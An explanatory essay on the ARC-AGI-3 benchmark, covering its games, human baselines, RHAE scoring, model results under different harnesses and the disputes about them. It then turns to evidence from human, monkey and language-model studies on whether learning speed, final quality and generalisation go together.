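Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called ls20 in which the player carries a symbol to a goal. The player must first rotate the symbol to match a target by touching a marker, then reach the goal before running out of energy. New players have to work out these rules by trying things.

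The games are turn-based, so nothing changes until the player acts. Like the earlier puzzles, they assume only Core Knowledge, and they avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but they accepted higher odds on first levels, such as 1 in 355 in the game ls20.

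The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public demonstrations. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning that ARC Prize uses them to test models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are used for the annual competition. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, with mostly different mechanics. A good score on the private games is therefore evidence of generalisation to unfamiliar games, though all the games share a format and come from one studio.

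### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested more than 450 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each person had one attempt at each game and no instructions. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them solved every level.

The baseline for a level is the upper median action count among the people who completed it. If four people finish in 10, 12, 18 and 30 actions, the baseline is 18, the third-best count. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count but switched to the median in April 2026, because in at least one game a lucky early choice could decide who had the lowest count.

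Many people fail to solve the games that ARC Prize describes as 100% solvable by humans. Its figures for the public games total 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) ended with the game solved. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. People who get stuck on a level don't count towards its baseline, so the baselines for later levels come from the more successful players. In sp80, for example, only two people finished the last level, and the slower of them sets the baseline.

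A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded games that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

In another respect, the baseline is generous. Participants got about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they solved, but nothing for using fewer actions. Careful players could probably have used fewer.

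The online commenter momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning ARC Prize chose its method to get that result. This seems too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules for selecting games and setting baselines. But 48% is a better figure than 100% for comparing AI with an average person.

### How the score works

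ARC Prize calculates RHAE in five steps:

1. For each level the agent completes, divide the human baseline by the agent's number of actions and square the result. A level it doesn't complete scores 0.
2. Limit each level score to 1.15.
3. Take a weighted average over the levels of a game, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
4. Limit the game score to the completed levels' share of the total weight.
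5. Average the game scores over all games.

In symbols, with h for the baseline, a for the agent's actions, l for the level, n for the number of levels and k for the number completed, the level score S and the game score E are

S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²)

E = min(1 + … + k, 1·S₁ + … + k·S_k) / (1 + … + n)

The published descriptions disagree about the limit in step 2. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 1.15² = 1.3225, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps a level's score at 1.15, and ARC Prize's notes on its official software describe a score cap of 115%. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, also applies the limit after squaring. The equation therefore probably contains an error.

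Suppose an agent plays a five-level game and fails the last level.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 40 | failed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The game score is (1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1)/15, or 36.7%. The limit in step 4 is 10/15, or 66.7%, so it does not change the score.

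The score measures speed by counting actions and range by averaging over unfamiliar games. It measures quality only as completion, since a level is either won or not. ARC Prize scores levels separately because their lengths vary so much. In the game vc33, people need about 50 actions for level 6 and fewer than five for level 1, so an agent's performance on level 1 would barely affect a simple total.

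### What a move is worth

Any score that combines speed and completion has to weigh one against the other. The agent in the example could gain 10 points by halving its actions on level 2. Completing level 5 would add 33 points at the human pace, but only about 8 if the agent took 80 actions, twice the baseline. So the score would reward this agent more for speeding up on an early level than for completing the hardest level slowly.

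Squaring causes this. Without it, halving the actions on level 2 would add 7 points and completing level 5 in 80 actions would add 17, so finishing the game would be worth more. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that takes twice as many actions as people. That is a reason for a steeper penalty, but not for squaring in particular.

The rising weights have the opposite effect, because they make late levels count for more. With equal weights and squaring, completing level 5 in 80 actions would add only 5 points, while the improvement on level 2 would add 15. ARC Prize gives early levels less weight because agents can sometimes complete them by chance.

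The cap of 1.15 limits how far efficiency on one level can make up for inefficiency on another. An agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. If it does that on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the human baseline on every level, but this has not been strictly true since it raised the cap from 1 to 1.15 in April.

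But efficiency can't make up for unfinished levels. An agent that completed four of the five levels with the maximum score would get 76.7% from the weighted average, but step 4 reduces this to 66.7%.

ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human median on a level, because long runs cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level that takes five times the baseline would earn only 4%. The effect is negligible for that level, but an agent can't skip levels, so it also loses all the later ones. An agent that needs six times the baseline on level 2 and matches people on the other four levels would score 87% with unlimited actions and 7% with the cut-off.

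momom2 argues that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure because it is so harsh below the human level and so insensitive above it. The score is insensitive above the human level, since an agent that uses half as many actions as the human baseline gets no more credit than one that uses 93% as many. But momom2 exaggerates the harshness below it. An agent that takes 10% more actions than people gets 83% of the credit for a level, and one that takes 50% more gets 44%.

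### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model, 0.5% on the semi-private games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8%.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

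ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores of later models, and Faisal reports how some of them did under the Standard harness.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

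ARC Prize defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human action efficiency on private games the system has not seen before. GPT-6.2 Astra does this when it can keep its reasoning. The choice of harness also affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra under the Standard harness but loses to it when each model is judged by its highest listed score.

Like any average, a score of 62.7% could describe very different agents. One might win every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, while another might play 63% of the games perfectly and fail the rest completely.

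Smaller models have fallen well behind on ARC-AGI-3, even when they are good at the older puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% and 57.5% on the older tests and 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. So ARC-AGI-3 requires something that the static puzzles don't test, although ARC Prize's results don't show whether that is exploration, memory or planning.

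Entrants in the annual competition work under much tighter limits. Banwait explains that their systems must run open-source models on a single graphics processor, without internet access, and finish all the games within nine hours. The winner of the first milestone scored 1.21%, and Banwait's system later scored 16.53%. Faisal reports that the eventual winner, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%, which left the $700,000 grand prize unclaimed.

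### Why keeping its reasoning helps a model so much

OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to find out why it scored low, and found two problems with the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only about 42 frames would fit, while some levels take people 50 actions.

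OpenAI then ran the model in a setup that kept its reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. It thought less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

We should expect this, because a model with fixed parameters can build on its experience only if the harness keeps a record of it. Deleting the model's conclusions does more damage with each level, because later levels depend on what the player learned in earlier ones. RHAE magnifies the difference, since an agent that takes twice as many actions because it forgets loses three-quarters of the credit.

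GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings fit this explanation.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

More thinking barely changes the model's score when its reasoning is preserved, but raises it a lot when the reasoning is not, probably because the model can reconstruct some of what was lost. More thinking also makes the run cheaper because the model needs fewer moves.

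Banwait argues that perception is the main difficulty, because people see a picture while models usually receive a grid of numbers. On the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after at least 200 actions when given numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when given a picture, compared with a human baseline of about 10. This was a single trial, and OpenAI tripled its score while still sending every frame as text. Perception may well have held back older models, but memory clearly matters too.

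### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize originally refused to count harnesses built for the test. It wanted to measure how well a system handles problems that nobody prepared it for, much like a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games. A harness can contain its designers' knowledge, so the score may partly measure their intelligence. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that only replays human moves from a lookup table, yet scores 100% on all the public games.

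Researchers built harnesses using three public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the rest of the public set. On a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On bp35 it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over reliably to unseen games. The results support that conclusion, but tr87 also shows that a model can have the necessary ability and still score zero without the right software.

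OpenAI replied that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings and prompt, and that the official harness used an unusual combination. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and uses the same two settings in its own products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's answer that one standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

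OpenAI has the better argument about these two settings. The settings contain no information about the games, and people in the testing centre could remember what they had thought a minute earlier. Deleting a model's reasoning also disadvantages companies whose models depend on it more. But ARC Prize's objection still applies to harnesses that contain strategies for the games.

By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores under both harnesses. This is sensible because the Standard score compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get. If an agent is a model together with its surrounding software, these are scores for two different agents. ARC Prize had also predicted that the companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own systems, as they had done with step-by-step reasoning.

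Neither harness can show how a company trained its model. ARC Prize counts training on large numbers of imitation games as overfitting, but it can't directly detect this from outside. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data predates the release of ARC-AGI-3 scored at most 30% in the official harness. The later jump might partly reflect practice on similar games, although newer models are also better at many other things. RHAE has no term for prior knowledge, so it can't separate the two explanations.

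### What Schema's parts contribute

Some harnesses do much more than preserve a model's reasoning. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, which Banwait lists under the public games. Zeng and colleagues tested their harness, Schema, with individual parts removed, which makes their results more informative.

Schema has the model write a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness runs this program on every move made so far and reports any wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct the program. The model can then use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves. When the model plays that sequence in the real game, the harness stops it as soon as something unexpected happens.

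On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with an ordinary coding harness, which let it keep notes and run code, and 99.2% with Schema. In total, it used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. An agent with that ratio on every level would score about 308% if RHAE had no caps, so the official score leaves out most of its advantage over people.

The researchers tested the parts with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten public games with the highest human action counts.

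| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without searching for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| With written notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checking predictions during play | 52.4% |

Every part helps, the last one most. Without it, the model kept following plans that had already gone wrong, and 58% of its actions came after the first wrong prediction. Programs also seem to be a better form of memory than notes. On one level of the game cn04, the model needed 279 actions with a program and 1,219 with notes, which makes the level score about 19 times as high with the program.

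None of these parts depends on the rules of a particular game. Schema also helped GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where the model won 19 of 21 games at medium effort, up from 11 without Schema. This suggests Schema is a fairly general way of learning, not a collection of hints. But all its ARC-AGI-3 results come from the public games, which are easier and were available for its designers to study. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, an earlier announcement by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, also relied on second attempts. If a game scored below 80%, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

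### Thinking costs nothing

*ARC-AGI-3* describes action efficiency as a single measure that covers data, time, computing and risk. It partly covers data and risk, since an agent that makes fewer moves sees less of the game and has fewer chances to lose. But ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, not time, reasoning, running programs or calling tools.

An agent could therefore simulate a million moves internally, play the best ten and be scored on only those ten. Banwait cites this as a reason to build agents that analyse and plan instead of experimenting. That is a good strategy when real actions are expensive or dangerous, but the score can be misleading when computing power is scarce.

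GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 per game over the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize's human testers received about $14 per game, plus $5 for each one they solved. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is the price of computing and the other is payment for people's time, but they show that RHAE leaves out large differences in cost. Two agents with the same score can also differ greatly in cost. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research in which one method of storing a game's history used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens (units of text that companies charge for) than specialised harnesses with similar scores.

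Leaving computation out of RHAE is defensible because we can count moves the same way for people and computers, but we can't do that with computing operations. ARC Prize deals with the omission by plotting each score against the cost of the run on its leaderboard.

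## Whether speed, quality and breadth go together

A merged score such as ARC-AGI-3's loses little information if agents that learn quickly also tend to end up performing well and to cope with unfamiliar environments. If these abilities don't go together, very different agents can get the same score, as A and B do when averaged over 134 trials.

### Correlation and the general factor

A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling straight line. To see what a correlation means for rankings, suppose we pick two agents at random from a population whose scores follow a bell curve.

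| Correlation between measures | Two measures favour the same agent | One agent dominates on all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 69% |

If the three measures have correlations of 0.8 with each other, the rule for merging them can matter in only about three out of ten comparisons, but this rises to nearly two-thirds if the correlations are 0.2.

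In the early twentieth century, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He attributed this to a single underlying factor, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. *Factor analysis* is a way to find a few such factors that could explain the correlations among many tests. A related method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. For ten tests, this sum captures 10% of the variation if the tests are uncorrelated and 55% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

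Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" (g) in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. It is therefore a fact about a population. Hernández-Orallo explains that the strength of g could change with the people or tasks tested, and that someone with a high g score may still consistently fail at some kind of task, so he measures generality separately.

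The correlation between two abilities depends on the group tested. Vocabulary and sprinting speed are correlated among children aged 6 to 16 because both improve with age, but the correlation might vanish among ten-year-olds. So we can infer little about monkeys or language models from even a strong general factor in people.

### Monkeys that learned to learn

In 1949, the American psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment on whether monkeys get better at learning. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) describes the design. In each problem, a monkey chose repeatedly between two objects, one of which always earned it food. Harlow then introduced a new pair for the next problem. The monkey could only guess on its first choice in each problem, so its second choice was the first that could show learning.

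The monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first 8 problems and on over 90% in the last 112 of the 344 problems. Harlow called this change from gradual to almost immediate learning the formation of a *learning set*.

The result shows that an agent's speed isn't fixed, since the same monkey would count as slow or fast depending on how many problems it had already met. It also connects speed with generalisation, because the monkeys carried something over from old pairs of objects to new ones. But the experiment followed the same animals over time, so it doesn't show whether the monkeys that learned fastest also generalised most widely.

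Practice on a few problems does not always help an animal learn new ones faster. Medin reports that the psychologist Arthur Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on six pairs of objects, and they then did about as well on new pairs as monkeys without that practice. In a later experiment, monkeys that had practised only on new problems did better on further ones than monkeys that had seen mostly repeated problems. Variety seems to help, although one group did very well after practising on all the combinations of only four objects. Other researchers found a small but reliable transfer between problems monkeys solved by sight and those they solved by touch.

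Psychologists also disagreed about what the monkeys had learned. Harlow described a generalised ability to learn this kind of problem, but he showed that part of the improvement came from losing bad habits, such as repeatedly choosing a favourite object. Medin argued that the monkeys could have learned what it is like to expect a reward, and carried that over to new objects, without forming any complex abstraction. Both accounts predict the same rising curve, but Medin's simpler account gives less reason to expect fast learning in a very different kind of task.

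Monkeys that learned new problems quickly could still remember old ones. Harlow doubted that his monkeys could still solve old problems on the first trial, but D. W. Bessemer later found that monkeys with learning sets had good memory of individual problems 24 hours later. They seemed to forget only problems where their first choice had been wrong.

### Comparing one species with another

A species might learn slowly because it has trouble seeing the objects or isn't very hungry. The American psychologist Duane Rumbaugh designed the *transfer index* to reduce this problem when comparing primates. The experimenter trains every animal to the same level, such as 67% correct, however long that takes, and then switches which object earns the reward.

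transfer index = percentage correct after the switch / percentage correct before it

An animal that gets 67% right before the switch and 60% after it has an index of about 0.90. All the animals start from the same level, so taking 200 trials to reach it doesn't lower an animal's index. Rumbaugh and his colleagues also trained animals to a higher level, 84%, before the switch. This extra training tended to help great apes after the switch but made it harder for some other primates, such as lemurs, to change their choice. Animals with the same initial competence can therefore adapt quite differently.

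The index doesn't remove all the effects of perception and motivation, since these can also affect performance after the switch. In the 1980s the British psychologist Euan Macphail went much further and argued that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans. A goldfish that learns more slowly than a rat may find the reward less attractive or the stimuli harder to tell apart. Rats form learning sets slowly with visual objects but quickly with smells, so a visual test would greatly underestimate them.

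Small changes to a test can affect the results even within one species. Medin mentions an unpublished experiment in which Allan Schrier and Harlow presented the first object of each problem alone, over a central food well they otherwise used only to get the monkeys used to the apparatus. The monkeys then seemed to learn almost nothing from a rewarded first trial. They probably weren't paying attention to the object, since they could learn in other versions of the task.

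The main objection to Macphail's hypothesis is that it is hard to refute, because someone can always suggest another untested difference in perception or motivation. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had already proposed a partial remedy, which is to vary hunger, reward and other conditions systematically. If goldfish do not match rats under any of these conditions, motivation becomes a less plausible explanation for the difference. Macphail's argument is still a good reason not to treat a difference in learning speed between species as a difference in intelligence without such tests, but it doesn't establish that all the species are equally intelligent.

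### Gains from practice in people

Herbert Woodrow, who defined intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity, tested whether people have a general ability to improve. In studies from the 1930s that he reviewed in 1946, people practised tasks such as adding numbers, rearranging letters into words and crossing out letters according to complicated rules. Stake (1961), in *Learning Parameters, Aptitudes, and Achievements*, reports that their gains were generally not significantly related to their intelligence test scores.

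Woodrow also fitted curves to the results and took the steepest slope as the best measure of the ability to improve. Even on two versions of much the same task, these slopes correlated at only 0.36. With a correlation that low, the faster learner of any two people on one version would also be the faster on the other about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Woodrow concluded that there was no general learning ability, only abilities for particular tasks. Other researchers found much the same when they measured gains. In 1941, Dysinger and Gregory reported a correlation of −0.06 between intelligence scores and how much students improved during a semester of psychology.

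The trouble is that gain scores are unreliable. A gain is the difference between two scores, and each contains some luck. If the first and last scores are equally reliable and vary equally between people, then

reliability of the gain = (R − r) / (1 − r)

where R is the reliability of each score and r is the correlation between them. Woodrow reported reliabilities of at least 0.9, which is very good. But if people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.8, the reliability of the gain is only 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Half the variation in the gains is then noise. A true correlation of 0.6 between gains on two such tasks would look like 0.3.

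Bad luck on the first test also biases the results, because it lowers a person's starting score and therefore increases their measured gain. This can make people who start badly seem to improve more, even if everyone improves equally.

Stake tried to avoid gain scores by fitting a learning curve for each pupil on each of 12 tasks, 2,880 curves in all. The tasks included solving an electric maze, memorising word lists and finding patterns in grids of numbers. He estimated how many errors each pupil would make before learning the task perfectly, and how sharply the curve bent, which he treated as a sign of insight.

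| Stake's measure | Correlation with the same measure on other tasks | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Curvature | 0–0.2 | 0.1–0.4 |

These are the lowest and highest of the median correlations for the 12 tasks. Within one task, by contrast, total errors and curvature correlated at around 0.8, so pupils' ranking changed little from trial to trial. This gives less support for merging speed and quality than it appears to, because a pupil who learns sooner will naturally make fewer errors in total. Total errors are closer to regret than to final performance, so the result doesn't show that fast learners end up better.

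The weak correlations between tasks are evidence against a strong general learning ability, and Stake's factor analysis produced four learning factors instead of one. However, most tasks had only six or so trials, and he had to use approximate curve fits because exact ones took too long on the computers of the time, so noise may have weakened these correlations too. His results do suggest a modest link between learning and IQ, which Woodrow had largely missed. Stake thought Woodrow's tasks involved little more than number ability and quickness of perception.

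### Do students learn at the same rate?

Koedinger and colleagues (2023) had far more data than Woodrow or Stake. Their 27 datasets contained 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 learners, from elementary school to college, in mathematics, science, language and computing. For each student and skill, their model was essentially

log(p / (1 − p)) = starting level + learning rate × number of previous attempts

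where p is the probability of a correct answer. Both the starting level and the learning rate are sums of an average, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill.

In Lee and colleagues' summary of the results, a typical student started at about 65% correct and gained 0.09 on the log-odds scale per attempt. The gap between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.83 for starting level but only 0.018 for learning rate. The corresponding gap in learning rate between skills was 0.132, so learning rates varied much more between skills than between students.

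Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found the same pattern among more than 15,000 users of MATHia, a mathematics tutoring program made by their employer. On the topic where learning rates varied most, a student at the 75th percentile learned only about 1.3 times as fast as one at the 25th. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analysed over 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' mathematical preparation was closely related to what they knew at the start but almost unrelated to how fast they learned.

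If this is right, a composite score would rank these students mostly by what they already knew (the equivalent of p_start for agents), because their learning rates hardly differ.

But the small spread may partly come from the choice of data. When Lee and colleagues used only the first ten attempts at each skill, the spread more than doubled in the typical dataset. They also split the practice sequences in nine datasets into short ones, with up to ten attempts, and longer ones. In all nine, learning rates varied more in the short sequences, typically more than three times as much, while the spread in starting levels was about the same. Long sequences can dominate the original estimates. In one dataset, they made up 16% of sequences but 80% of attempts. Simpson and colleagues used the same model on the same kind of data, so the criticism applies to their replication too. They also warn that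 the model is new and estimated some of its quantities poorly.

Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, raises a more basic problem from his experience of teaching mathematics. The model starts counting only after students have read an explanation or heard a lecture, so it treats whatever they learn from that as prior knowledge. Two students might know equally little before a lesson. Afterwards, one gets 75% of questions right and reaches 80% after three or four attempts, while the other gets 55% right and needs 13 to get there. Both improve by about 0.1 per attempt on the log-odds scale, although the first learned faster overall.

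This is a strong objection to the claim that people learn equally fast. As with agent C, a high starting level can mean either prior knowledge or fast learning that nobody recorded. To tell which, we would also need to test students before the lesson. Skycak also argues that the differences in rate are larger than they look, because students at the 75th percentile learn twice as fast as those at the 25th. That ratio seems too high, since the medians reported by Lee and colleagues imply about 1.2.

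According to an explanation quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, where Koedinger works, all the systems in the study created favourable conditions for learning, such as active practice and immediate feedback. Students could differ more where they have to find out for themselves what to practise, as an agent does in a new environment. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, a laboratory study of learning to recognise visual objects, 22 people completed all 64 tasks, and some consistently outperformed others. This is evidence that some people are generally better at learning, at least across similar tasks, but average accuracy doesn't separate how fast they learned from how accurate they eventually became.

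### Benchmark scores across language models

For AI systems, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, applied principal component analysis to scores from dozens of models and found that one component captured about half the variation. Every benchmark, from science questions to programming, had a positive weight in that component, so models that did well on one usually did well on the others.

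A second component was only borderline significant, and the rest were consistent with noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at long tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness".

The correlations are high even between different kinds of benchmark. Epoch AI reports a median of 0.68 for pairs from different categories and 0.79 for pairs from the same category. In earlier analyses from 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found a single general factor.

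Part of the general factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations. Suppose four old models score 20 or 30 on each of two benchmarks, and four new ones score 70 or 80, with one model in each generation for every combination of scores. The correlation is 0 within each generation but 0.96 across all eight models. Someone choosing between two of the new models could not use their scores on one benchmark to predict which would do better on the other.

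Missing scores may have a similar effect. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps in its component analysis with estimates from the most similar models. This method is standard, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks will have similar scores on others, which is close to what the analysis is meant to test.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores today, but only the deep explanation predicts that a high general score will carry over to an environment nobody trained for.

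Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because it seems to reflect Anthropic's choice to concentrate on some skills. The ARC-AGI-3 results also fit this explanation, since some models that did well on the older puzzles did badly on the games. Hernández-Orallo reports an older example from a competition for programs meant to play video games in general, in which different programs did best on different games.

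More importantly, these benchmarks mostly measure skill rather than adaptation. A model usually answers each question without a chance to practise, so its score is closest to first-trial performance on a learning curve. A general factor in these scores means that models skilled in one subject tend to be skilled in others. A model could have such broad skill because it learns quickly or because, like agent C, it starts with a great deal of knowledge.

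Researchers who measured learning itself in machines have sometimes found that speed and quality don't go together. MC-AIXI learned slowly but scored highest in the longest runs, and the more efficient of Baker and colleagues' two object-recognition programs forgot far more. These are only a few programs, some much simpler than today's models, so they can't establish whether speed and quality are correlated across current AI systems.

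A better test would give many models released within the same few months the same unfamiliar environments, with the same harness and enough trials for their learning curves to level off. Researchers could record each model's first-trial performance, time to threshold and final level, and calculate how closely the three measures correlate. Repeating the test with another harness would show how much the pattern depends on the way the model stores its experience.

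### How far the evidence supports one number

People who are good at one skill tend to be good at others, and the same is true across language models of different generations. A single number can summarise skill fairly well in those populations, although it may be of little use for models of the same generation. The evidence on learning is weaker, and it suggests that learning abilities are not as closely linked. In people, learning on one task only modestly predicts learning on another, though noisy measurements probably make the link look weaker than it is. In monkeys, learning speed depends heavily on what the animal has practised, and differences between species may be due to the test as much as to the animal.

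Very little of this evidence measures speed, quality and generalisation separately in the same agents, so we don't know whether they are independent. It also gives us no good reason to assume that a fast learner will eventually perform well or cope with unfamiliar environments. Until someone has measured how the three correlate in the kind of agent being compared, it is safer to treat them as separate abilities.

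## What a composite score can and cannot show

Agent A scores 0.67 and agent B 0.53 on the plain average over the three invented environments. These two numbers alone don't establish that A adapts better than B, that it would also do so in other environments, or that it is the right agent for a particular job. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

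A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its designers intend. A test of adaptation can leave out part of adaptation, as ARC-AGI-3 leaves out thinking time, or it can measure something else, such as prior knowledge.

One way to check whether a score measures adaptation is to remove the ability to adapt and see whether the score falls. If we erase an agent's memory after every trial, it can't adapt. In the first environment, A's average reward over 200 trials would fall from 0.67 to 0.10 and B's from 0.74 to 0.10, but C's would stay at 0.80. Average reward is therefore a reasonable measure of adaptation for A and B, but not for C. We can also change something irrelevant, such as the colours in a puzzle, in which case the score should not change.

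*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts something outside the test, such as later performance at work. Researchers usually measure it as the correlation between the score and that outcome. A test can have predictive validity without measuring adaptation, and vice versa. A vocabulary test may predict school marks well even though it doesn't involve learning any words, and an excellent measure of adaptation may be a poor predictor of performance in a job that never changes.

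### Better here, better elsewhere

The most modest conclusion is that A adapts better than B in these three environments. This conclusion requires the same clock, horizon and harness for both agents, similar prior knowledge, and enough runs to rule out luck. Suppose we run each agent 20 times in each environment, and the standard deviation of its average reward across runs is 0.09. The standard error of the difference between the two composite scores is then about 0.016. A's lead of 0.14 is nearly nine times that, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

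Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. Epoch AI had language models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started at a higher level. There was no sign that models had become better at learning during play. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has found that frontier models score higher on average than the median human player. That is a large improvement in skill, but we can't tell from an average whether the models now learn from practice.

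Errors in a test can make models' scores wrong without changing their ranking much. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, correcting the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark raised models' scores but left their order broadly similar.

To conclude that A would adapt better in other environments, we have to treat these three as a sample. A's lead over B varies so much between them that the standard error of the average lead is now about 0.21, larger than the lead itself. More runs in the same three environments would hardly reduce it, so we would need more environments.

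### Twice as intelligent, or as intelligent as a person

A claim that one agent is twice as intelligent as another requires a scale with a true zero and equal units, which composite scores rarely have. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent that takes 1.4 times as many actions as the human baseline on every level scores about 50%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. The first agent's score is double the second's, but the only clear meaning of that ratio is that the first agent used about 30% fewer actions.

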